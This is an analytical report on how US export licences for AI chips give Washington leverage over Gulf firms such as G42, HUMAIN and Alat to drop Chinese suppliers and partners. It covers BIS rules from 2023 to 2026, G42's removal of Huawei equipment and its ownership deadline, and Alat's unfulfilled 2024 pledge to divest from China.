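# Alat and US pressure on Gulf AI firms over Chinese technology

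## How export licences give Washington a say over Gulf AI firms

Alat, G42 and HUMAIN are state-backed Gulf companies, and each has had to decide how far to avoid Chinese technology for the sake of American partners. Alat is a manufacturing company owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2024 its chief executive said it would divest from China if the United States asked. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), removed Chinese hardware before Microsoft bought a stake in it in 2024. HUMAIN, an AI company that PIF launched in May 2025, buys American chips under licence.

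The US government has influence over Saudi and Emirati AI companies because it controls the sale abroad of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, though it has no general legal power over whom these companies hire, buy from or invest in. The most sought-after chips come from American designers such as Nvidia. The government controls sales through export licences, each of which permits a particular sale abroad, often with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences. BIS calls the controlled chips and the servers that contain them "advanced computing items".

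### One sale, step by step

If HUMAIN orders a few thousand Nvidia chips for a data centre in Saudi Arabia, US law applies even if the finished servers never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs the chips in California, but a Taiwanese manufacturer makes them, and the servers may go to Saudi Arabia from another foreign country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, "reexports" (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Under its foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims jurisdiction over goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology, software or equipment, including Nvidia's chips. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope when it rewrote its chip controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note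 to clients.

Whether the sale needs a licence depends largely on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into Country Groups, which determine how strictly it treats exports to them. Countries in Group A:5 get favourable treatment. Those in Group D face restrictions, and the subgroups give the reason: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Saudi Arabia is in D:3 and D:4. The bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already listed it in both, and the August 2026 version still listed it in two Group D subgroups. BIS therefore listed Saudi Arabia over missiles and chemical and biological weapons long before the trade in AI chips began, and later used the same list for processors.

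The company that ships the chips applies for the licence. That may be Nvidia, a server maker or an American cloud provider. HUMAIN appears in the application only as the recipient or end user, so it depends on the supplier to make the case to BIS. The supplier therefore has its own commercial reason to ask about Chinese partners before it files.

BIS then reviews the application. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which extended the controls to the Gulf, officials presume approval for a buyer in a D:4 country. They presume denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a D:5 country such as China. This test does not cover whose network equipment a Saudi company runs or which Chinese firms it has shares in, but officials can consider both at their discretion. They used that discretion more strictly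 than the presumption of approval would suggest. Washington had balked at direct exports to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf until it approved sales to G42 and HUMAIN in November 2025, according to Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025).

The conditions on a chip export licence can give Washington a say over the rest of the buyer's business. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Chavez (2025) expected licences for both Gulf countries to prohibit Chinese-origin technology and personnel, require activity logs and audits, and give the United States a right of inspection. An earlier approval, in September 2024, had allowed chips into a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE with limits on access and use. BIS can set more detailed conditions, as it did for sales to China itself in a January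 2026 rule in the Federal Register. The rule requires the recipient to screen its customers so that no prohibited party can use the chips over a network. It also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States.

Checking compliance is harder once the chips have left the United States. BIS stations an Export Control Officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities to watch for smuggling networks. Logs and inspections can also help, if the licence provides for them. In October 2025 Chavez found no public security agreement between the US and Saudi governments, and oversight of HUMAIN's projects appeared to depend on ordinary export controls, Saudi governance and the companies' own compliance staff. BIS's best sanction may be refusing the next application, since HUMAIN has said it wants hundreds of thousands of chips over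 five years and future shipments to Saudi Arabia also need licences.

### The rules from 2023 to 2026

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. The restrictions reached the Gulf the following summer, without a public rule. In an August 2023 quarterly filing, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it of a new licence requirement for some of its A100 and H100 chips, then its leading products, when sold to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips* quoted the filing and noted that it did not name the countries. Nvidia expected no immediate material effect on its results, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia's AI chips hit new curbs*.

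The public rule followed on 25 October 2023 and took effect on 17 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to every country in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the favourable groups A:5 or A:6. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* lists Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Oman among the countries covered. BIS said in the rule that it feared chips sold to these countries would be diverted to China or Macau. It also closed a second route by requiring a licence for any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever that buyer is. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters of this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

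In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a global system. The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, such as the UK, Canada and Japan, could buy chips freely; China, Russia and other blacklisted countries were at the bottom; the Gulf states fell in between. The rule offered that middle group access to chips in return for security measures. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* described the aim as getting large clusters of chips to buyers who would accept certain safeguards. A commentator in AGBI's *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* (2025) saw the rule as turning the terms of Microsoft's deal with G42 into a framework for many countries.

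Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule's requirements from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, told an investment forum in Riyadh that week that the rule had "literally restricted the diffusion" of American technology. Reuters reported that he argued the United States could manage the security risks without blocking the spread of its chips.

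Gulf buyers still needed licences after BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, because it went on enforcing it for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies with Chinese parents, wherever they are located. Saudi buyers returned to the position they had been in in November 2023. The UAE stayed in the same position until July 2026, when BIS moved it to Group A:5 and let its government and a list of approved entities receive AI chips without a licence, a status no other Middle Eastern state had, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

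The current rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and dates from 19 November 2026. It formally deleted the AI Diffusion Rule and wrote the licence requirement for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 back into the regulations. It also added five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. As of December 2026, Saudi Arabia remains a D:4 country, so AI chips above the control thresholds need a licence to go there. BIS exempts American companies that meet reporting rules in the five added countries, but not in Saudi Arabia.

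The bigger change concerns remote access, in which a customer uses chips over a network without taking delivery of them. BIS issued an opinion in 2009, and confirmed it in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a third country. Now the shipper needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

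BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which is small compared with the data centres the Gulf is planning. BIS counts sites together if an operator has networked them to work as one. It excluded commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

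A Gulf operator's duty continues after the chips are delivered. If a data centre later takes on Chinese customers and passes the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence, even though no chip has moved. Operators that already served such customers must get a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date if they want to continue, or face restrictions on future exports. BIS also warned that it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, or downgrade their export status. Morrison Foerster's lawyers called some of the agency's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

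### What worries Washington and what the Gulf offers

US officials have two separate worries about China in the Gulf. One is diversion. Smugglers could move the chips onwards, a Chinese company could rent them, or Chinese partners could learn how to build and run large AI systems. The remedies are limits on who may handle or use the chips, and a data centre that uses Huawei switches could in principle comply with these limits.

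The other worry is that Gulf states might build their clouds, networks and data centres on Chinese equipment and come to depend on its suppliers, which could happen even if no chips leaked. According to Chavez, one of the main American aims in the region, where China has already made inroads, is for critical digital infrastructure to run on US rather than Chinese technology. The remedy is for buyers to replace Chinese equipment or drop Chinese suppliers, and for American firms to fill the gap.

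The two worries can lead to opposite policies. People who worry most about diversion will want to refuse or delay licences, while those who worry about dependence will see each refusal as a sale for Huawei. Chavez warns that time for American partnerships may be running out as China's own chips and cloud services improve. Much of the change from the Biden rules to the approvals of November 2025 seems to reflect less concern about diversion and more about dependence, though the remote-access rule suggests that concern about diversion remains.

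Gulf governments want to use oil money to build an AI industry. HUMAIN says it wants to process 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030, with 6.6 gigawatts of computing capacity, and it cannot come near that without a steady supply of advanced processors. In exchange, the Gulf can offer the capital, energy and land that American AI companies need for large data centres. In the UAE's biggest project, the Emirati side provides the site, the money and the hosting, while OpenAI and other American firms are to run the models and cloud services. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) also puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion and lists it among the grounds for closer ties.

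### What counts as leverage

Here, A has leverage over B when B needs something that A can credibly either supply or withhold, and B has no good substitute for it.

Gulf firms need large numbers of American chips for their AI plans, and those chips require a US export licence. A Chinese processor may be good enough to run a finished model but not to train a new one, and buying one may lead Washington to refuse the firm's next licence. As Chinese chips improve, the US will lose some of the leverage it gets from the lack of good substitutes, whatever the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does.

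Washington's leverage depends on firms believing that it will supply chips if they comply and withhold them if they don't. BIS can withhold chips. It made the UAE rule without a public comment period, under an exemption in the 2018 act, and it could tighten the terms again the same way. But a firm that removes Chinese equipment bears the cost immediately, and will do so only if it believes it will then get chips. Licensing gives firms no reason to comply if Washington refuses every application or approves every one.

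The definition describes a capacity, which may not explain why a company acted. A company with a Chinese supplier and an American licence application may drop the supplier because Washington asked, because Microsoft asked, or because it had found a better product. Determining which reason applied requires evidence about the particular case.

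## G42: from removing Huawei equipment to considering American ownership

G42's chief executive publicly explained why he was dropping Chinese suppliers, so there is more evidence about motive than in most such cases. The company's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that the United States sanctioned in 2020, had provided G42's technology infrastructure, according to Fortune (2023).

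### The break with Chinese suppliers

In 2023 American officials pressed G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon in person, according to The Decoder, which drew on a New York Times investigation from that November. Officials feared that G42 could pass American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. The CIA had also written a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao.

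Xiao answered in an interview with the Financial Times in early December, saying "We cannot work with both sides." G42 would phase out purchases from Huawei and buy American hardware instead. Fortune quoted him as saying the US government and American partners had given G42 the impression that it needed "to be very cautious". He also gave a commercial reason, saying of Chinese AI companies: "Frankly speaking, they're not leaders in this domain."

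On 9 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements for American goods. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) cited G42's business with Chinese military companies and intelligence services. Space War reported that G42 categorically denied the allegations. According to EnterpriseAM, the company said its strategy in advanced technology since 2022 had been to align with US partners and not engage with Chinese companies. That is hard to reconcile with Xiao's announcement a month earlier that G42 would start phasing out Huawei.

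The fullest account of what G42 gave up is *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on a research visit to the country in late 2024. A G42 representative said the company was scrapping Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Another admitted that a sizeable part of it had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42 sites and seen workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. This is the best corroboration available, but Microsoft had an interest in the equipment being gone, and visits to some sites cannot show that every site is clear.

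G42 had also owned stakes in ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor. It told the CSIS group that it had sold them in November 2023, although Fortune still counted $100 million of ByteDance shares among G42's holdings that December. In February 2024 G42's investment arm, 42X, told the Financial Times that it had "divested from all its investments in China". Bloomberg then reported in July 2024 that a new Abu Dhabi investment company, Lunate, had taken over the holdings. Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees Lunate. CSIS judged this more a reorganisation than a true divestment, which seems right. The hardware probably mattered more for security, since a passive stake in ByteDance doesn't give anyone in China access to a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

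Other Emirati companies did not follow G42. In February 2024, the state-owned telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei that included its data centres. As of 2021, e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. The CSIS group found it odd that Beijing had not publicly objected to G42's removal of Chinese equipment, since it has retaliated against other countries for similar steps. The group wondered whether the two governments had a quiet understanding, but had no direct evidence of one.

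### Microsoft's investment and Microsoft's chips

G42's first large return came four months after Xiao's interview, when Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it binds only G42 and Microsoft, and the two governments advised on it. Microsoft says it commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards in cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. Semafor reported in September 2024 that it also barred G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and required Microsoft's permission before G42 could share the technology with other governments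 or militaries. Microsoft thus took on some of the policing that the US government would otherwise have to do through licence conditions.

White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called the partnership a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, Fortune (2024) reported. Some in Congress remained uneasy, and in July 2024 the Republican chairs of two House committees asked for a classified briefing on G42, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

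The chips went to Microsoft first. Licences from the Biden administration let it build up computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400. Microsoft is filling that second allowance with the far more powerful GB300, so it will ship far fewer than 60,400 processors.

G42 gained from this as a builder and partner, but it also wanted its own chips. It told the CSIS group that it hoped to build 10 to 100 times the capacity in its Microsoft agreement. One executive complained that the cost of compliance was driving customers to rivals with looser controls. An Emirati official said the government was reluctant to decouple further from China until Washington explained how the UAE could get out of Group D:4. G42 had broken with Huawei a year earlier but still had no American approval to receive chips directly.

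### The campus and the controls inside it

The Trump administration offered much more. On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi under a new framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus, American companies will help operate it, and the computing power will be reserved for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and both governments said they would tighten checks on customers.

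Fortune (2025) reported that draft terms would have let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. G42's first direct approval, given jointly with HUMAIN's in November 2025, was for up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of its yearly share under the draft. In May 2026, almost two and a half years after Xiao chose the US over China, the UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed that the first batch of chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

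G42 has to run these chips inside what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, as it said when it announced the approval in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. This is a set of rules and technical controls that G42 developed under the guidance of both governments. G42 lists four main elements:

- limits on who can enter the building and who can log in to the machines
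- screening and authorisation of staff
- continuous monitoring, with logs of activity
- separation of the regulated chips from the rest of G42's systems

The controls follow principles in a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The CSIS group looked at an earlier version of G42's security measures and found that many were standard for commercial data centres. The group could not tell whether the measures would stop a determined state because it had no details of how G42 applied them.

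In February 2026 G42 promised to go further with a "common operating picture", a system that would show US officials where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It also plans to track work on the chips cryptographically, down to the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. This is aimed at remote access, which physical security doesn't prevent. However, a log can identify the account that used the chips, but not necessarily the person behind it. In an April 2026 statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational" but said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture.

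In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the campus was expected to reach 200 megawatts by the end of the year, 4 percent of its planned capacity.

### The rule of 10 July 2026

BIS moved the UAE from Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. That move would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips for most countries, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only buyers it approves.

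| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Military and other sensitive goods under a licence exception | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless BIS approves them | No, unless BIS approves them | – |

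A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon heads and G42 helped found.

G42 and Core42 are the only companies on the list whose approval runs out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that they will have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The rule does not define "U.S. company", so it is unclear whether G42 would need American majority owners, an American headquarters or just a parent company registered in the United States. Under a note to the list, the approval expires automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Taken literally, this means G42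 would need BIS to act even if it became a US company in time. If the approval lapses, G42 can still buy chips, but its suppliers will need licences again.

G42 welcomed the rule and did not mention the deadline. But within days the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. They were also considering setting up a new company in the United States, and had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment and does not appear to have announced a deal by early December 2026.

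The talks are striking because G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* argues that each of G42's concessions has secured only temporary permission, and that American ownership is the only arrangement that would not need renewing. This is fair about the concessions but goes too far about ownership, because BIS can still rewrite the list, whoever owns the companies on it.

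### The disputes over G42's record and the Trump family's business

Critics doubt that G42 should have the chips at all. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye noted that the report relied on two sources for its claim about the transfer to Huawei, which G42 denies. In *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, described the technology as flight software and said the report should slow American AI exports to the Gulf.

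The alleged transfer happened before G42's break with Huawei and did not involve AI chips, so it is weak evidence about whether the present controls work. But if the intelligence is right, G42 was helping a company tied to China's military at about the time it says it began to avoid Chinese partners in advanced technology. That would be a good reason to rely on inspections rather than assurances. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports a newer worry among critics of the July rule, that the computing power could end up rented to Beijing.

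The other dispute is about why the Trump administration was so generous. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front. At least $31 million more went to the family of Steve Witkoff, a co-founder who became Trump's Middle East envoy. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board. In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX would use its digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

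These figures come from *American National Security for Sale*, by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. *American National Security for Sale* also lists ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE, including the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and the approval of G42's 35,000 chips. The senators say the sequence raises "the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. They document the payments and the timing, but no promise or instruction that connects the payments to the policy actions.

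Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, rejected the charge at a congressional hearing in February 2026. He said it assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, whereas the United States wants to export AI chips. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had severed its Chinese ties. The joint approval for a Saudi company suggests a wider policy of selling chips to the Gulf. But Helberg's answer cannot settle the matter, because the senators suspect that the money encouraged the administration's eagerness to sell. No investigation has found improper conduct, according to TNW.

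The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mostly defence-related reasons for the July rule. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in the 2026 Iran war. It also mentions the UAE's commitment to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure. A Reuters report, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), also mentions the country's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. According to the Wall Street Journal, Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began.

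### How much the chips explain

American leverage over chips explains G42's 2023 break with Chinese suppliers fairly well. Xiao said G42 had to choose, and Emirati officials told the CSIS group they were willing to decouple in AI because they believed American technology was ahead. But Washington also had other means of pressure, including the threat of the Entity List, and Microsoft offered money as well as chips. The effect was also limited, since G42 changed its suppliers but Lunate kept the Chinese shares and e& kept working with Huawei.

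The break with Huawei explains less of what G42 received from 2025 onwards. It was probably necessary for the direct approvals but not sufficient, since G42 had made it under Biden and waited almost two years. In between, the administration changed, and with it the American view of exports. If Helberg is right that Washington wants to sell, Washington also had less to bargain with than in 2023. The UAE's move to Group A:5 owes more to the Iran war and Emirati investment than to G42's removal of equipment from its data centres, unless the senators' suspicion turns out to be correct.

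US leverage is clearest in the ownership condition, because BIS gave G42 only nine months of access while giving the government agencies and the American companies open-ended access. G42 is state-backed and its chairman is the national security adviser, so it would not lightly discuss selling control to foreigners. Bloomberg's sources said it was doing so because it needs chips after April 2027. BIS could weaken its position by renewing the approval without a change of ownership, because G42 would then have little reason to take the next deadline seriously.

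## Alat: the 2024 pledge to divest from China and what followed

In May 2024, Alat's chief executive offered to divest from China if the US government asked. G42 had already dropped its Chinese suppliers. Alat was three months old and wanted to run factories, so it needed American AI chips much less than G42 did.

### What Alat was for

Saudi Arabia's crown prince and de facto ruler, Mohammed bin Salman, announced Alat on 1 February 2024. He chairs both the company and its owner, the Public Investment Fund (PIF). According to PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches 'Alat'* (2024), Alat would help make the kingdom a global hub for electronics and advanced industry, powered by clean energy. It would make more than 30 categories of product, including robots, computers, communication systems and mining machinery. One of its seven business units covered semiconductors. PIF expected Alat to create 39,000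 jobs and add $9.3 billion to the non-oil economy by 2030.

The plan depended on foreign manufacturers bringing products and expertise to Saudi Arabia. Alat (2024) announced its first four partners on 20 February: SoftBank of Japan for industrial robots, the American company Carrier for air conditioning, the Chinese company Dahua for surveillance equipment, and Tahakom, a Saudi firm that develops traffic systems.

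Alat's $100 billion is best read as planned spending over about six years, not money it already held, though journalists often call Alat a $100 billion fund. Alat said only that it would invest that much by 2030, and the Reuters report *Saudi tech firm Alat to partner with SoftBank, others* (Cornwell, Magid and Uppal, 2024) says it "aims to". The plan was very large even for PIF, whose total assets were then around $718 billion. The Lenovo, Dahua and SoftBank deals together come to at most $2.35 billion, including the partners' own contributions.

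### What Midha promised

Amit Midha, a former Dell executive, made the pledge in an interview with Bloomberg at a conference in California, and TIME republished the story. According to the story's opening, "the country" would divest from China if the United States asked, but Midha's quoted words were narrower. He said the requests so far had been "to keep manufacturing and supply chains completely separate", but that if the Chinese partnerships "would become a problem for the US, we will divest".

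The requests Midha described were for separate supply chains. Alat could keep both Chinese and American partners as long as it did not mix their factories and suppliers. Divestment would mean selling investments or ending ventures, and Midha offered that only if Washington decided that separation was not enough. He did not say which partnerships Alat would leave or how quickly.

It is also unclear whom Midha could commit to divesting. "We" most naturally means Alat, and Schwartz (2025), in the Harvard Business Law Review column *Thicker Than Artificial Intelligence*, notes that nothing indicates Midha spoke for PIF more generally. But Midha's chairman was the crown prince, and Midha would have been rash to say this in public if he expected the crown prince to object.

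Midha was also looking for business. He told Bloomberg that Alat wanted "trusted, secure partnerships in the US", and Arab News quotes him as saying that the Saudis could be "supporters for US captaincy of building AI infrastructure". A conditional promise was an easy way to reassure American partners, since Alat would not have to act on it until Washington asked it to divest.

### The reported demand that Saudi Arabia choose

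Bloomberg had reported a tougher message from US officials, who told their Saudi counterparts that they needed to choose between Chinese and American technology if they wanted to build a semiconductor industry. Another version of the story said Saudi Arabia could not have American help in developing AI and chips if it kept Chinese technology.

The message was part of negotiations over a much larger deal. Saudi Arabia would get security guarantees, advanced weapons and help with civilian nuclear power, and might establish diplomatic ties with Israel. The crown prince would limit Chinese technology in his country's most sensitive networks in return for major American investments in AI and quantum computing, according to ArcaMax's *US and Saudis near defense pact meant to reshape Middle East*, a syndicated copy of a Bloomberg report. Chatham House's *A US–Saudi deal deserves its own scrutiny,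 regardless of Israeli normalization* (2024) predicted that Washington would go further and ask for an end to major Saudi investments in China and to cooperation on high-end technology.

Most of this comes from unnamed people or analysts' expectations. Cyprus Mail (2024) reported that the White House spokesman John Kirby said on the record on 20 May that the two sides were "closer than we've ever been" to an agreement. It also reported that the deal would probably halt Saudi purchases of Chinese arms and restrict Chinese investment in the kingdom, but it did not attribute those terms to Kirby.

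Midha is the only named person in these reports who described what the US had asked of Alat, and he described the milder request. Both accounts may be right, since officials could have told the Saudi government that it would have to choose between the US and China in AI and chips, while asking a new manufacturing company only to keep its partners apart. The reported terms of the pact covered "sensitive networks", which would not obviously rule out a Chinese laptop factory.

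### What Washington could withhold from a manufacturer

G42 depends on finished AI chips, whose export BIS can block. To make electronics, Alat instead needed partners with products to manufacture and engineers who knew how to make them. A chip plant would also need highly specialised machines, many of them from American companies, and enough foreign customers to pay for it.

The US government has some leverage over all of these. It can require export licences for chipmaking equipment and technical know-how, keep certain devices off the American market, and review foreign investments in companies with American businesses. It can also discourage American firms from working with a company that has Chinese partners, without issuing an order.

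But most of these things had substitutes. Alat could find partners in Japan, Germany or China, and it could sell laptops and air conditioners in the Middle East and Africa without the American market. The exception was semiconductors, the one business Alat never managed to start. Washington had the most leverage there, because few companies have the expertise and American equipment is hard to avoid.

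### Dahua, Lenovo and the missing American partners

Alat's venture with Dahua was an obvious candidate for divestment. The two companies agreed in February 2024 to invest $200 million in a joint company, Alat AIVisio Technology, and a Saudi factory for surveillance products. Dahua (2024) called the factory its first manufacturing site outside China.

By then the US had restricted Dahua for more than four years. BIS put the company on the Entity List in October 2019, with a policy of refusing licences by default. In March 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added Dahua's video surveillance and telecoms equipment to its Covered List. New equipment on that list cannot get FCC authorisation for certain purposes. According to SpyLedger, an online database of surveillance companies, neither measure is a sanction or a blanket ban on Dahua's products. Dahua's equipment was still on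 the Covered List in February 2026, when the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026) proposed fining the company $188,491 for failing to file its subsidiaries' contact details on time.

Alat's managers must have known about Dahua's position when they signed. US officials could have started with the Dahua venture if they had wanted to test Midha's promise. They may have cared less about cameras than about chips, or been satisfied if the venture stayed separate from Alat's American partners.

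Alat signed the second Chinese deal, which was ten times as large, on 28 May 2024, less than three weeks after Bloomberg published the pledge. It agreed to lend Lenovo, the world's largest maker of personal computers, $2 billion for three years without interest. Lenovo's *Strategic Collaboration with Alat and Proposed Issuance of Convertible Bonds* (2024) sets out the terms. Alat can take shares instead of repayment when the loan falls due. At the initial price, those shares would give it nearly 11 percent of the company. Alat can also nominate one director. In return, Lenovo agreed to put its regional headquarters in Riyadh and build a factory in Saudi Arabia.

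This deal was conditional on clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government panel that reviews foreign stakes in American businesses for security risks. Lenovo has operations in the United States, including manufacturing. Under the filing, Alat or Lenovo could waive several other conditions, but not this one. In January 2025, Lenovo announced that the deal had received all required regulatory approvals, almost certainly including CFIUS's (Lenovo, 2025).

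The Biden administration had a formal opportunity to stop Alat's biggest known Chinese investment and apparently let it through, even though its officials were reportedly telling the Saudis to choose between the United States and China. CFIUS reviews risks to American businesses, not a foreign country's choice of suppliers, so allowing the investment was not an endorsement of the partnership. But the review gave officials an obvious opportunity to hold Midha to his pledge to divest from China.

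The terms would also make it awkward for Alat to keep that pledge. Alat can demand early repayment only if Lenovo's shares stop trading, control of the company changes, or Lenovo defaults, so a request from Washington to divest would not be grounds for repayment. Unless Lenovo agreed to release it, Alat would have to find another buyer for the bonds or wait until they fall due in early 2028. If Alat had expected to have to divest soon, it would probably have negotiated terms that made it easier to exit.

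In September, Hommadi (2026) reported in *Lenovo set to begin Saudi production in late 2026* that Lenovo's Riyadh plant was on track to start large-scale commercial production before the end of the year. The plant is Lenovo's largest outside China and will make laptops, desktops, servers and Motorola smartphones for the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa. A regional factory fits the request for separate supply chains fairly well.

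Midha said in May 2024 that Alat would announce partnerships with two US technology companies by the end of June and invest alongside an American investment firm. He would not name them or say which sectors they were in, as Rai reported for the news site Zawya. No matching announcement appears to have followed. The Carrier deal doesn't count, since Alat had already announced it in February.

There is also no public sign that Washington later asked Alat to divest, or that Alat did so, though officials may have asked privately. On the available evidence, Alat kept its Chinese partnerships, added a much bigger one, and did not get the new American partners that Midha had promised.

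### Why Alat gave up on chips

Early in 2026 PIF dismissed Midha, and Alat dropped its plans to invest in semiconductor production. Martin (2026) first reported this in Semafor in April, in *Saudi's $100 billion electronics fund removes head, drops chip ambitions*, citing people familiar with the matter. Alat reassigned its chip team and laid some people off. It kept its other electronics projects and was moving the resources meant for chips to a newer Saudi plan to become a global data-centre hub.

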